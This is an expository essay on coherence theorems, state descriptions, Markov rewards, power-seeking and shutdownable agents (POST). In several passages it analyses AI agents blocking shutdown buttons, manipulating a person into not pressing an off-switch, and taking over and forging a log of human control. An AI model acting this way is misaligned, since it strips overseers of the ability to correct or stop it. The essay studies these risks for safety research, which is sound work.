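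Both conditions matter. Suppose the description records only whether the robot has ever switched rooms, and the robot stays first and then switches whichever room it is in. It passes because it always finishes having switched at least once. The counter is a finer description because it separates one switch from two. With the counter, the robot fails if one switch and two must have different values, as the table shows, and passes only if they may have equal values.

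A finer description often gives the agent more to respond to, so the set of policies can grow. Suppose a lamp shows which room contains food, and we add the lamp to the description. If we also add policies that react to the lamp, a robot that always goes to the likelier room may no longer have the best policy for finding food.

An agent may satisfy more than one coarsest description, so we can't always decide which goal to attribute to it by choosing the coarsest, even though that is the most demanding test it passes. Consider the robot that stays first, then stays if it is in room 0 and switches if it is in room 1. Under the room description, it maximises being in room 0. Under the description that records only whether it has ever switched, it maximises never having switched. Switching back from room 1 is consistent with this second goal, because by then the robot has already failed to achieve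 it.

Each of these descriptions has two classes, and the only coarser one has a single class, under which nothing passes. Neither is finer than the other, because "in room 0" groups no switches with two, while "has switched" groups one with two. So the robot has two coarsest descriptions under which a goal passes, and the goals differ. We may prefer the first because its goal gives the robot a reason to return from room 1, but this introduces a new principle, that a goal should explain as many choices as possible. A similar ambiguity arises for trained agents when two goals fit their training equally well.

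### The toy coherence theorem

The two-room robot that stays in either room fails because it chooses room 0 over room 1 in one situation and the reverse in another. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) generalises this. In its setting, the agent sees the complete state at every step, and the state and the agent's action together determine the next state. The policy can depend on the state and the time. Only the state at a final time T has any value.

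Some policies are optimal only if every final state has the same value, and the theorem identifies these policies. The simplest example is a policy that always stays put in a world where every state can be reached from every other in one step. If the policy is optimal, A must be at least as good as B, because the agent stays in A when it could move to B, and B must be at least as good as A for the same reason. This holds for every pair, so all the states must have the same value.

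The general proof works backwards from T. Let V[S,T] be the value of final state S. For earlier times, let

V[S,t] = max V[S′,t+1], taken over the states S′ reachable from S in one step

This is the best final value the agent can still reach. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a next state with the highest V. Suppose the agent can move to either A or B from each of two different states, and an optimal policy moves to A from one and to B from the other. Then A and B must have the same V at that time. An optimal policy reaches a final state worth V[A,t] from A and one worth V[B,t] from B, so the two final states must be equally good.

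If X must equal Y, and Y must equal Z, then X must equal Z. Longer cycles of choices also force equality. In an example from Wentworth's earlier essay, an agent chooses a cookie over a pizza, the pizza over a carrot, and the carrot over the cookie. If we allow ties, all three must have the same value, although other foods may still be better or worse.

To state the condition exactly, we draw an arrow from final state X to final state Y whenever the policy ends in X from some situation in which it could still have reached Y. Each arrow means that X must be worth at least as much as Y. The theorem excludes exactly the policies for which we can follow arrows from any final state to any other. For every other policy, we can group the states that must have equal utility and number the groups so that every arrow between groups points to a lower number. These numbers give a non-constant utility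 function.

A policy can therefore make contradictory choices and still pass. For example, the robot that switches first and then stays does so with the counter. The theorem excludes only policies whose contradictions force all the final states to be equal.

Wentworth and Lorell note that the theorem doesn't involve money pumps or anyone trying to exploit the agent, and that the proof extends to agents that are only approximately optimal. If the agent may lose up to ε, an inconsistent choice between A and B implies that the values of A and B differ by at most ε. The proof doesn't extend to agents that can't see the whole state, because a value function over earlier states no longer makes sense for them. This is a serious limitation for learned agents, most of which observe only part of the state, although Wentworth and Lorell expect the main lessons to carry over.

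### Goals at a distance

The theorem depends on the rule that nothing before T earns a reward. Without that rule, any policy would be optimal for some set of rewards, much as in Shah's construction. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. Charges in the right places can produce any field, but in a vacuum, away from the charges, only some fields are possible. Similarly, a goal restricts an agent's behaviour when the things the agent cares about are far from its present decisions. They conclude that if an agent fails the test but we can still model it well as a utility maximiser, its goals must be mostly short-range.

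This fits Byrnes's view that preferences about the distant future make an agent look like a goal-seeker. He thinks an agent that cares about the world five seconds from now and adopts new preferences every five seconds would look much less like one.

An agent can fail the test and still have long-term goals. A comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to always act with honour and integrity. His choices might not maximise any utility function over final states.

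One critic of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem objected that it starts by assigning utilities to outcomes, whereas coherence theorems usually start with preferences and derive utilities from them. The critic also asked why a very capable AI should maximise anything over the outcomes that people find interesting. Wentworth used to answer that developers will train AI to use resources efficiently, because they care about resources and can measure them. He now prefers to argue that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave as if it were maximising something far away. This argument requires a notion of space and time but not of resources.

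The critic replied that we are still free to choose the distant properties, so we can redescribe any short-sighted system as a long-sighted one. The two-room case partly supports this. The robot that always switches fails under the room description but passes when the counter is included, even though T is the same and nothing before T has any value in either case. Distance in time restricts behaviour only after we decide which differences between distant states count.

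### When paths never rejoin

Under the theorem, an agent's choices can be contradictory only if it faces the same pair of options in two different situations. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post gives the example of a building with a front door, a side door, and two prize rooms, A and B. If only the final room matters, and the rooms aren't equally good, no optimal policy goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door. But if the state also includes the route, and there is a bonus for having gone straight ahead, then "A by the front door" and "A by the side door" are different states, and such a policy can be optimal.

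If the state includes the whole history, the possible courses of events from a given starting state form a tree whose branches never rejoin. Let X be the final state that the policy reaches from the start. Every state from which X is still reachable lies on the path to X, and from each of these the policy continues to X. Give X a value of 1 and every other final state a value of 0. On the path, the policy achieves 1, and elsewhere all its options are worth 0, so it is optimal in every state. The theorem then excludes no policy, provided there are at least two final states. Another commenter pointed out this exception, and the reply was that it is technically correct.

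In the two-room case, the robot's possible paths rejoin completely, partly or not at all, depending on the state description. Under the room description, the robot can reach either final room from either room it could be in after its first choice. With the counter, a final count of 1 is the only one it can reach in two ways, from 0 by switching and from 1 by staying. With full histories, it can reach each final state in only one way.

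A third commenter asked what happens if the agent also cares about the state at some intermediate time, since one could copy that state into all the later ones. The reply was that the theorem can handle this case, but is substantive only if there is a lot of "empty space" in which nothing earns a reward. Whether the physical world records its past so completely that its paths never rejoin is a separate question.

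### The length of a step

A description of the world also has to divide time into steps. One critic of Byrnes's distinction between preferences about future states and all other preferences uses the example of a school day. If each lesson is a state, a pupil who loves history and tries to end up in that class has a preference about states, while a pupil who wants the breaks evenly spaced has a preference about the trajectory. If the whole day is a single state, even spacing becomes a property of that state. For someone planning what to learn in history, the natural states might be "the Iron Age" and "the 21st century", and a preference for studying them in order would again be about a trajectory.

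*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2022) distinguishes two ways of simplifying a decision problem. A state abstraction determines which changes in the environment count as substantive. For a hiker, reaching the river and seeing the bridge might count, but a change in the weather might not. An action abstraction groups behaviour into longer units, so walking to the bridge can be one action instead of thousands of steps.

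Longer steps can also change which policies pass. Suppose an observer checks on the two-room robot only after both of its choices, and treats the whole period as one step. Four of the eight policies take the robot from room 0 back to room 0, and the other four take it to room 1. The observer no longer considers what the robot would have done if its first choice had led to the other room, so each policy looks like a successful attempt to reach the room where the robot ends up. All eight pass, even though the state is still just the room.

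So merging steps can make the test easier to pass, whereas if ties are allowed and the policies stay the same, merging states can only make it harder. The refinement result doesn't apply to merged steps, because merging steps changes which choices the observer compares. Moving T to just after the first choice also makes all eight policies pass, because the only choice left to assess is whether to stay or switch, and either option takes the robot to a room it might have wanted to be in.

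## Do records of the past turn every preference into one about future states?

Ngo's author, who wants at least one reader a year for a thousand years, and Shah's musician, who wants to play a whole song, both care about a course of events. So does someone who wants humans to remain in control of AI, and not just to end up in control. A utility function over final states can still represent these goals if some feature of the final state records the relevant earlier events.

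Suppose U assigns a value to each possible trajectory. Records of the past are enough to replace U with a utility function over final states exactly when all trajectories that end in the same state have the same value. Each final state then gets the value its trajectories share. If two trajectories with different values end in the same state, no single value for that state can match both.

For example, suppose we check three times whether people (P) or a machine (M) is in control, and the state is the result of the latest check. PPP and PMP both end in P, but people remain in control only in PPP. Now add a warning light that comes on the first time the machine has control and then stays on. Both sequences still end with people in control, but the light is off after PPP and on after PMP, so "Humans remain in control" is now a goal about the final state. The author could use a similar light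 that comes on after any year without a reader, and the musician needs only a count of the notes played correctly so far.

### The limits of rewards on states

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over many steps, so the total can depend on the states at many times and not just the last. For example, the author could lose a point for every year without a reader. The original goal is slightly different because it is all or nothing.

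Suppose the goal covers only two years. It is worth 1 if someone reads the book in both years and 0 otherwise. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the two years, each depending only on whether anyone reads the book in that year. We need

r₁(read) + r₂(read) = 1
r₁(read) + r₂(unread) = 0
r₁(unread) + r₂(read) = 0

Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives r₁(unread) + r₂(unread) = −1. But two years without a reader should be worth 0, the same as one year without a reader, so no such rewards exist.

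*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies this limitation in general. A Markov reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. The paper considers tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. It proves that, for each type, there are tasks in some environments that no Markov reward can express. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all earn the highest expected total reward from the starting state and every other policy earns less.

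Their simplest example is an agent on a grid with the task "always move in the same direction". The state is the agent's position, and the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that no reward makes exactly these four policies optimal from every cell. If "always left" and "always up" are both optimal, then left and up are both best moves in every cell. A policy that goes left in some cells and up in others therefore makes a best move everywhere, so it is optimal too, even though it changes direction.

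The agent's position can be a partial record of its past. If the agent always starts in the same cell and its moves never fail, we can reward every move away from the start along the start's row or column. The agent then does best by following one of the four straight paths. This reward still can't distinguish "always left" from a policy that would turn in cells it never reaches, so the theorem holds, but the two policies produce the same movements. If moves sometimes slip, the agent can reach a cell by several routes, and its position no longer shows which way it set out.

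Adding the agent's last move to the state makes it possible to reward picking a direction and keeping to it. A reward of 1 for any first move, and for every later move that repeats the one before, makes this behavior optimal. Bowling and colleagues point out that the theorem limits only rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space.

On a grid of 25 cells, recording one move raises the number of states from 25 to 125, counting "no move yet" as a fifth possibility. Recording the whole history adds far more states, since there are more than a million possible sequences of ten moves. Abel and colleagues leave out rewards that depend on the whole history partly because this growth would make such rewards hard to learn.

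The obstacle also arises outside contrived tasks. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

### Reversible physics

The physical world may already contain all the memory that any goal could need. In a closed system with deterministic and reversible dynamics, two different states never lead to the same later state. The complete state at time T therefore fixes the complete state at every earlier time, and in principle we could run the dynamics backwards and recover the whole trajectory. For any utility function U over trajectories, define

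v(s_T) = U(the trajectory that ends in s_T)

This v is a utility function over final states, and it ranks trajectories exactly as U does.

Byrnes accepts that a ranking of the possible states of the world at midnight on 1 January 2050 is equivalent to a ranking of histories up to that moment, but he calls this an irrelevant technicality. Under this equivalence, an agent that wants to tell the truth right now would count as having an "unfathomably complicated preference" about the positions of atoms decades later.

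Ngo also considered the argument when he discussed the author's goal, noting that the basic equations of quantum mechanics are reversible. He set it aside because he doubts that our expectations about advanced AI should depend on such low-level physics. He added that if the argument works, preferences over states have all the same problems as preferences over trajectories.

But the argument only shows that the actual final state determines the actual history. An agent choosing between actions also has to rank the histories its other options would have produced, and those might end in the same state.

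The two-room robot whose wheels never slip can either stay where it is or switch to the other room. We can undo either action if we know which one the robot took. But if the robot starts in room 0, it ends up there whether it stays twice or switches twice. So even if every action is reversible, we can't always tell from the final state which actions occurred.

This example treats the robot's choice as an input from outside the system. A closed system includes the robot's motors, battery and memory, and the robot's actions follow from the system's earlier state. A different action then requires a different earlier state, and two different states never evolve into the same state. Staying twice and switching twice would leave the robot in the same room but with, say, a different battery charge and air temperature.

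But the alternatives can't then share exactly the same past, because if the laws are deterministic, a robot in one exact state can only do one thing. To ask what would have happened if it had switched, we can imagine that the state before the choice was slightly different. Each alternative then obeys the laws throughout, so each has its own final state and v ranks them all correctly. Or we can keep the past as it was and imagine a break in the laws at the moment of choice. The argument then fails, because running the laws backwards from the final state gives a past without the break. Two alternatives might even end in the same state, like two stays and two switches.

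The argument also fails for coarse descriptions, which merge states that have different pasts. If the two-room robot makes ten choices, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and 512 of them end in each room. Adding a count of switches to the description separates some of these sequences, but the 252 with exactly five switches still end in the same state.

The same happens with a drop of ink in a glass of water. An hour later the water is evenly grey, whether the drop fell on the left or the right. The molecules are in different positions in the two cases, but people would normally describe both glasses the same way. Similarly, someone who reads the author's book in year 300 makes a lasting difference to the positions of atoms, but may leave nothing that anyone could find 700 years later.

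We can therefore turn every preference over histories into one over final states, as long as the description is detailed enough that different histories always end in different states. But under such a description, paths that split never rejoin, and Wentworth and Lorell's theorem rules out no policy.

### The logbook

A less extreme version of the argument uses ordinary records. The critic of Byrnes who gave the example of the school day also imagined a world where someone writes down every event in a logbook as it happens. In that world, a preference about what happens between now and the distant future can be restated as a preference about what the logbook will contain in the distant future. The critic acknowledged that this depends on the log being accurate, but argued that our world is full of records and that nobody could secretly alter all of them consistently.

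Byrnes replied by considering two extreme cases. If the agent can alter the logbook, it will, and this looks like ordinary goal-seeking. If the logbook is perfect and tamper-proof, Byrnes thinks it no longer makes sense to say that the agent has preferences about the state of the world at a future time. It is more helpful to say that it has preferences about histories, which its designers happened to give it by using a logbook. Such an agent will look less like a goal-seeker.

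Most real records are somewhere in between. Suppose an agent cares only whether the log shows an unbroken period of human control. If it leaves people in charge, the log shows this only 95% of the time, because the clerk occasionally makes a mistake. If it takes over and then forges the log, the forgery succeeds with probability p. The agent will take over whenever p is greater than 0.95.

Many separate records make forgery much harder. If the agent had to forge 50 records, each with an independent 90% chance of success, it would succeed with all of them only about 0.5% of the time. This supports the critic's point, but the records may not be independent, since a single password might give access to all 50. And the other records protect against forgery only if the agent's utility depends on them or someone will use them to correct the log.

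If nobody can alter the log, the agent still meets the definition of a future-state maximiser under a description that includes the log. Byrnes's objection is that the label could lead people to expect the agent to use any route to its preferred final state, when only the routes it approves of lead there.

An agent could also care about the events themselves and use records only as evidence. The critic worried that if designers used a detector to encourage good behaviour, a capable planner would learn to fool it. Byrnes compared this with Sally, a person trying to save the rainforest. She judges plans by her own understanding of what would save it, so she would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had succeeded. He conceded that people can apply concepts like hers in conflicting ways in unusual cases. A colleague with nominally the same goal might strongly oppose something Sally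 does to save the rainforest.

Even a perfect log of events may not record whether an AI could have been switched off. Another commenter argued that this depends on what would happen if someone tried, not on whether anyone does. Byrnes had suggested a ranking in which the best result is that he doesn't press the off-switch, the next best is that he presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is that he presses it and the AI stays on. The commenter objected that an AI with this ranking would have a reason to manipulate him into not pressing the switch. The ranking only requires that the press and the shutdown occur together, whereas people want the press to cause the shutdown.

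### When do agents try to stay in operation?

If we can redescribe a preference over histories as one over states, we need to know whether doing so changes what we should expect the agent to do. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has studied this question for instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that when rewards are on states and the environment has certain symmetries, optimal policies tend to seek power, for example by staying in operation and keeping options open.

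In a later essay, Turner compared rewards on states with utility functions over histories. His example is an agent that sees a black-and-white image, with four pixels in the smallest version, and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the first step, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it can go on changing the image.

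The tendency to survive depends on how many distinct outcomes the agent can still reach after each first move. After surviving the first step, the agent has 49 more choices among four pixels, so it can produce 4⁴⁹ sequences of images, or about 3 × 10²⁹. After dying, it can see only one sequence. But if the utility function also depends on the agent's actions, a dead agent still has 4⁴⁹ different futures, because it can go on choosing pixels even though nothing happens.

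| What utility depends on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Tendency to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 16 | Moderate |
| The sequence of images | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | Very strong |
| The sequence of images and actions | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | None |

In the first row, Turner counts all 16 possible images. Since every step flips exactly one pixel, only half of them can occur at any given step, but the comparison is much the same.

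If we assign values to the outcomes at random, the probability that the best outcome requires survival is 16/17 in the first row, almost 1 in the second and 1/2 in the third. Turner's results don't need random values. He takes any utility function and considers the variants that reassign its values among the outcomes. If dying is best under one variant, swapping the value of the death outcome with that of a survival outcome makes surviving best. In the first two rows, many more swaps work in this direction than in the other. In the third row, we can pair every future after dying with one after surviving, so as many variants favour dying as surviving.

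One of Byrnes's commenters cited Turner as finding that preferences over trajectories lead to even more power-seeking than preferences over states. Turner's essay supports this for sequences of observations. But when trajectories include the agent's actions, he found that the tendency to seek power disappears and optimal behaviour looks like random twitching. He proved this for deterministic environments and conjectured that it also holds in stochastic ones.

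Turner's result also depends on what the agent's observations record. He notes that if each observation shows the agent's previous action, a sequence of observations and actions can be written as a sequence of observations alone. Similarly, if the dynamics are reversible and the agent sees the complete state, each sequence of actions leads to a different state of the world. The tendency to survive then disappears even for utility functions over states. Under this description, every preference is about future states, so knowing that an agent has such a preference gives no reason to expect it to resist being switched off.

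A critic of the 2021 theorem similarly pointed out that we can add a log of the agent's actions to any state description. The agent's options in the rest of the world stay the same, but its possible paths now form a tree in which every branch has equally many continuations, so no state offers more power than another. The reply was that the log differs from other small parts of the environment because the state divides neatly into the log and everything else. This explains why the log has such a large effect, but we still have to decide whether the agent's goals can depend on it.

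A commenter on Turner's essay described a chess experiment that partly illustrates this. The programs searched ahead and scored the resulting positions at random, and those that searched deeper beat those that searched less deeply. A move that leaves a player more options leads to more positions, so it is more likely to lead to the one with the highest random score. Having more options is also useful in real chess. A program that looks only at the position after its next move has no tendency to favor moves that leave it more options.

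These results are counts of utility functions, so we can't read them as probabilities without assuming something about which functions agents are likely to have. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we learn little about how an agent will behave from knowing what happens under most rearrangements of its values. Turner still considers the essay's narrow technical claims correct, but in 2023 he called it "practically irrelevant to alignment" because reward functions aren't goals and trained policies aren't optimal. By then, he and Tadepalli had extended the theory to agents that aren't optimal and can't see the whole state. They argue that a way of making decisions tends to produce power-seeking if it is easy to redirect towards different goals.

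### Near and distant goals

Byrnes links power-seeking to goals about the distant future. The critic replied that an agent whose preferences cover only the next five seconds hardly seems to have preferences, because its behaviour isn't coherent enough to show that it favours some things over others.

Byrnes answered that he meant a planner's internal preferences, such as a person's preference for saying what is on their mind or holding their fork in their left hand. These are preferences in the everyday sense, but they don't rank possible states of the world at some future date.

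If physics is reversible, we can rewrite the preference about the fork as one about the state of the world in 2050. The rewritten preference would favour the same actions, so it would give the person no new reason to acquire money or avoid death. A preference about the distant future therefore isn't enough to predict power-seeking. The agent must also value an outcome it can bring about in many ways, such as there being many paperclips.

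A small change in what utility depends on can also change the prediction. In a discussion of Turner's results, one commenter proposed a utility function that is 0 if the agent ever disables its off-switch and otherwise equals some positive function of the final state. An agent with this function has a strong reason to leave the switch alone, even if disabling it would lead to a better final state. We could turn this into a preference over final states by adding a light that shows whether the agent has ever disabled the switch. But the light records only what the agent has done, so the agent could still persuade someone else to disable the switch.

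### Preferences between lives of equal length

Elliott Thornley, a researcher at MIT, has proved that agents meeting six conditions will block a shutdown button whenever they prefer the outcome they expect if nobody presses it. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about what it did to the button. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this becomes implausible once the history includes a request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. An agent that cares about human wishes may likewise treat blocking the button differently depending on whether someone has asked it to stop, though whether a trained agent would care about those wishes is a separate question.

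*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an approach that doesn't rely on the agent caring about human wishes. Under POST ("preferences only between same-length trajectories"), the agent has preferences between many trajectories with the same number of steps before shutdown, but none between trajectories of different lengths. If it wants paperclips, it prefers a ten-step life with five paperclips to one with four, but has no preference between either of these and a twenty-step life, however many paperclips the longer life contains.

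Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Lacking a preference differs from giving X and Y equal utility. Someone might choose at random between pistachio ice cream and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No three utilities fit these choices, because pistachio's would have to equal those of both kinds of mint, while mint with chips would need a higher utility than plain mint. In Thornley's terms, the preferences are incomplete, so they violate the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

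This could expose the agent to money pumps, and it might then complete its preferences to avoid them. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but he argues that designers only need it to be possible.

Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different lengths. If two options X and Y give some chance to each of the same lengths l, it chooses X over Y whenever

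Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the trajectory has length l, and the sum runs over all the lengths.

For example, suppose that a short life is worth 2 and a long one 10, and that the agent has only a 10% chance of a long life. Blocking shutdown would raise that chance to 90% but make either life worth 1 less. An ordinary maximiser compares 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 with 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, and blocks shutdown. Thornley's agent compares 2 + 10 = 12 with 1 + 9 = 10, and doesn't block it. Even if it only wants paperclips, it acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will shut down.

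Training an agent to choose at random is difficult with an ordinary reward. If the agent sees the complete state, at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* notes that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. Thornley solves this by making the reward depend on a history that the agent can't see. The agent repeats the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts, and earns less for choosing a length that it has already chosen often.

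Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this on small grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. In one grid, the agent has two steps, which is enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it presses the button, it gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4. The target behaviour is to press the button half the time and take the best available coin in either case. On the i-th attempt, the agent's reward is

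λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where c is the value of the coins it collects, m is the most it could collect in a life of that length, a is how often it has already chosen that length, and k is the number of lengths available. They set λ to 0.9. With two lengths, choosing the same one for the third time in a row multiplies the reward by 0.9, while choosing the other one for the first time multiplies it by about 1.11.

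Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured neutrality, which is how randomly the agents chose between lengths, on a scale where an even split between two lengths scores 1 and a 79:21 split scores about 0.75. They also measured usefulness, the expected fraction of the available coins that an agent collected given the length it chose. Agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness. A language model that chose between written options scored 0.96 on neutrality and 1.0 on usefulness. These are early results in simple settings, and no agent could resist shutdown in a more sophisticated way than pressing a button.

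Thorstad objects that the measure of usefulness does not reflect the coins a neutral agent gives up. In his example, the agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press the button and collect two coins in five steps. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral one does so only half the time and collects fewer coins on average. The neutral agent would still press the button only half the time even if doing so gave access to a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent that always chose the longer life to get more coins would violate POST. Thornley argues that agents with the preferences he proposes can still be useful in the ordinary sense.

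Whether such an agent maximises anything depends again on the description. Suppose it chooses at random between a short life with 2 points and a long life with 4. In another grid, where the best coin in a long life is worth 5, it chooses at random between a short life with 2 points and a long life with 5. If outcomes include only the points and the length, no utility function fits, because the short life would need the same utility as both long lives, and the agent prefers 5 points to 4 in lives of the same length. If outcomes also include which coins were available, utility can be defined as the fraction the agent collects of the best possible total for the chosen length. Every choice then has a utility of 1, so the agent counts as a maximiser, although a longer life gives it no extra utility.

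## How can a goal be inferred from behaviour once a description is fixed?

Suppose an observer has chosen a description and found that a robot is a future-state maximiser relative to it. At least one utility function then fits the robot's policy, and usually many do. How far the observer can narrow them down depends on the choices the robot faces.

Suppose the flat also has a cellar, so the robot can end up in the kitchen, the hall or the cellar, and its moves never fail. If it goes to the kitchen when it could reach any of the three, the observer learns only that the kitchen is at least as good as the other two. If it then picks the hall over the cellar when the kitchen door is locked, the observer has a complete order, ignoring ties. The utilities 2, 1 and 0 fit that order, and so do 100, 1 and 0. If the flat also has a balcony the robot can never reach, its choices don't show where the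 balcony belongs in the order.

Gambles reveal more. Suppose the robot can stay in the hall or take an unreliable lift, which goes to the kitchen with probability p and otherwise to the cellar. If the robot is indifferent when p is 0.3, then

u(hall) = 0.3 × u(kitchen) + 0.7 × u(cellar)

The hall is worth 0.3 if we set the cellar at 0 and the kitchen at 1, and 19 if we set them at 10 and 40. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that we can choose only the zero point and the unit freely. But the observer has to know what probability the robot itself assigns to the lift reaching the kitchen.

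If rewards can arrive at any step, we may not be able to tell from an agent's behaviour when it values something. Suppose the robot starts in the hall and gets one point for ending up in the kitchen. It would earn the same total if it gained a point each time it entered the kitchen and lost one each time it left. The two rewards favour the same policies, so we can't tell from the robot's choices which one it is pursuing.

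An observer who allows constant utility functions can't establish from behaviour that the agent cares about anything. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, trace this problem to early work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Russell (1998) and Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Later methods therefore add a principle for choosing between reward functions, such as preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue, however, that simplicity isn't enough when the agent is irrational.

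### The empty fridge

The same walk across a flat to an empty fridge could come from an agent that wants food and believes the fridge contains some, or from one that knows the fridge is empty and wants to cool down in front of it.

Even if the observer knows that the agent wants food, different combinations of beliefs and utilities can produce the same behaviour. Let v be the value of food to the agent, b the probability it gives to there being food in the fridge, and d the disutility of walking there. The agent walks to the fridge if bv is greater than d. By moving the fridge further away, the observer might find that the agent stops going once d exceeds 1. This shows that bv is 1, but the agent could be very hungry and pessimistic (v = 10, b = 0.1) or less hungry and more hopeful (v = 2, b = 0.5).

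The observer could also show the agent that the fridge is empty. If the agent then stays away, that supports the food explanation. If the agent keeps going back, the observer can still claim that it expects someone to restock the fridge.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) defines goals and beliefs together for this reason. It assumes that the observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer then imagines an environment that receives the system's actions, returns sensor readings and sometimes produces a success signal that the system can't see. The observer may attribute this environment to the system, as its beliefs and goal combined, if the system's policy maximises the probability of at least one success. The attribution doesn't depend on the real environment. For the fridge agent, the observer could imagine an environment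 where the fridge is full and eating counts as success, or one where the fridge is empty and standing next to it counts as success.

McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some imagined environment exactly when it is deterministic. A random policy can't be the only optimal one because, if it is optimal, so are the deterministic policies it mixes. For any deterministic policy, there is an imagined environment in which any departure from it removes all chance of success.

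This result relies on beliefs where Shah's construction relied on an odd utility function. Suppose utility can depend only on whether the robot ends up in the kitchen. A robot that twitches left, right, right can still count as maximising its chance of being there if we say it believes this exact sequence is the only way in. So restricting the outcomes doesn't make the attribution informative unless we also restrict the beliefs.

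The remaining ambiguity is also much larger than a choice of zero point and unit, because the imagined environments that fit a policy can have nothing in common. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rank these environments. They suspect that limits on an agent's memory and computation might provide a way to do so.

They also show how a goal can distort the beliefs an agent appears to have. Suppose a courier robot has to make at least one delivery. Its first attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, which takes it to street X. If the attempt fails, the robot ends up on street Y. It can't tell which street it is on. Turning left on X would lead to a second delivery, and turning right on Y would lead to its first delivery. The robot should turn right, because a second delivery is worth nothing to it. An observer who forgets that the robot may already have succeeded will conclude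 that it thinks it is on Y, although its evidence favours X by nine to one.

### Ranking goals by probability

Many goals fit the same behaviour, so an observer can try to work out how probable each one is. Caspar Oesterheld took this approach in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (2016). According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), he combined Dennett's intentional stance with Bayes's theorem in cellular automata but didn't consider specific models of behaviour. Cellular automata are simulated worlds made of cells that change by fixed rules.

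For a utility function u, Bayes's theorem is

P(u | behaviour) = P(behaviour | u) × P(u) / P(behaviour)

The observer gives each candidate utility function u a prior probability P(u), then works out how likely the behaviour would be if the system had u. The probability of each u given the behaviour is the product of these two numbers, rescaled so that the probabilities for all candidates add up to 1.

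The middle step needs a model of how goals lead to actions. Suppose the robot wants to reach one of two rooms, the kitchen or the hall, and makes the best move for its goal nine times in ten. It makes three moves that favour the kitchen. The probability of this is 0.9³ = 0.729 if it wants the kitchen and 0.1³ = 0.001 if it wants the hall. With equal priors, the probability that it wants the kitchen rises to 0.999. With a prior of only 0.01 for the kitchen, it rises to 0.88. If the observer assumed instead that the robot makes the worst move for its goal nine times in ten, the same three moves would be evidence that it wants the hall.

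### Agents and devices

All of this assumes that the system has a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use Bayes's theorem to compare that assumption with an alternative, that the system is a "device" whose outputs follow directly from its inputs. Their method has three steps:

1. List the possible devices and give each a weight. The weighted average of the probabilities they give to the observed actions is M_d.
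2. List the possible goals and weight them too. For each goal, work out the best actions and assume that the agent takes one of them except for an unknown share of errors. The weighted average is M_g.
3. Give "agent" and "device" a prior of 1/2 each. The probability that the system is an agent is then M_g / (M_d + M_g).

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move could depend only on its last move and on what was in the cell in front of it. This still allowed more than 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. The only possible goals were the four balloons.

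When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds that it was an agent rather than a device were about 940 to 1. On another run, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough. The odds were even higher, almost 100,000 to 1, because that balloon was hard to reach. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was almost certainly a device. Neither hypothesis predicted 100 random moves well, but the device hypothesis was more probable, at 0.92.

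A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall also counted as a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that one could be tempted to say it wanted to avoid walls, but that goal wasn't on their list. In another case, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. Its movements favoured "device" by about a trillion to one if goals couldn't change during a run, but the same movements favoured "agent" by about 700 trillion to one when Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to switch goals.

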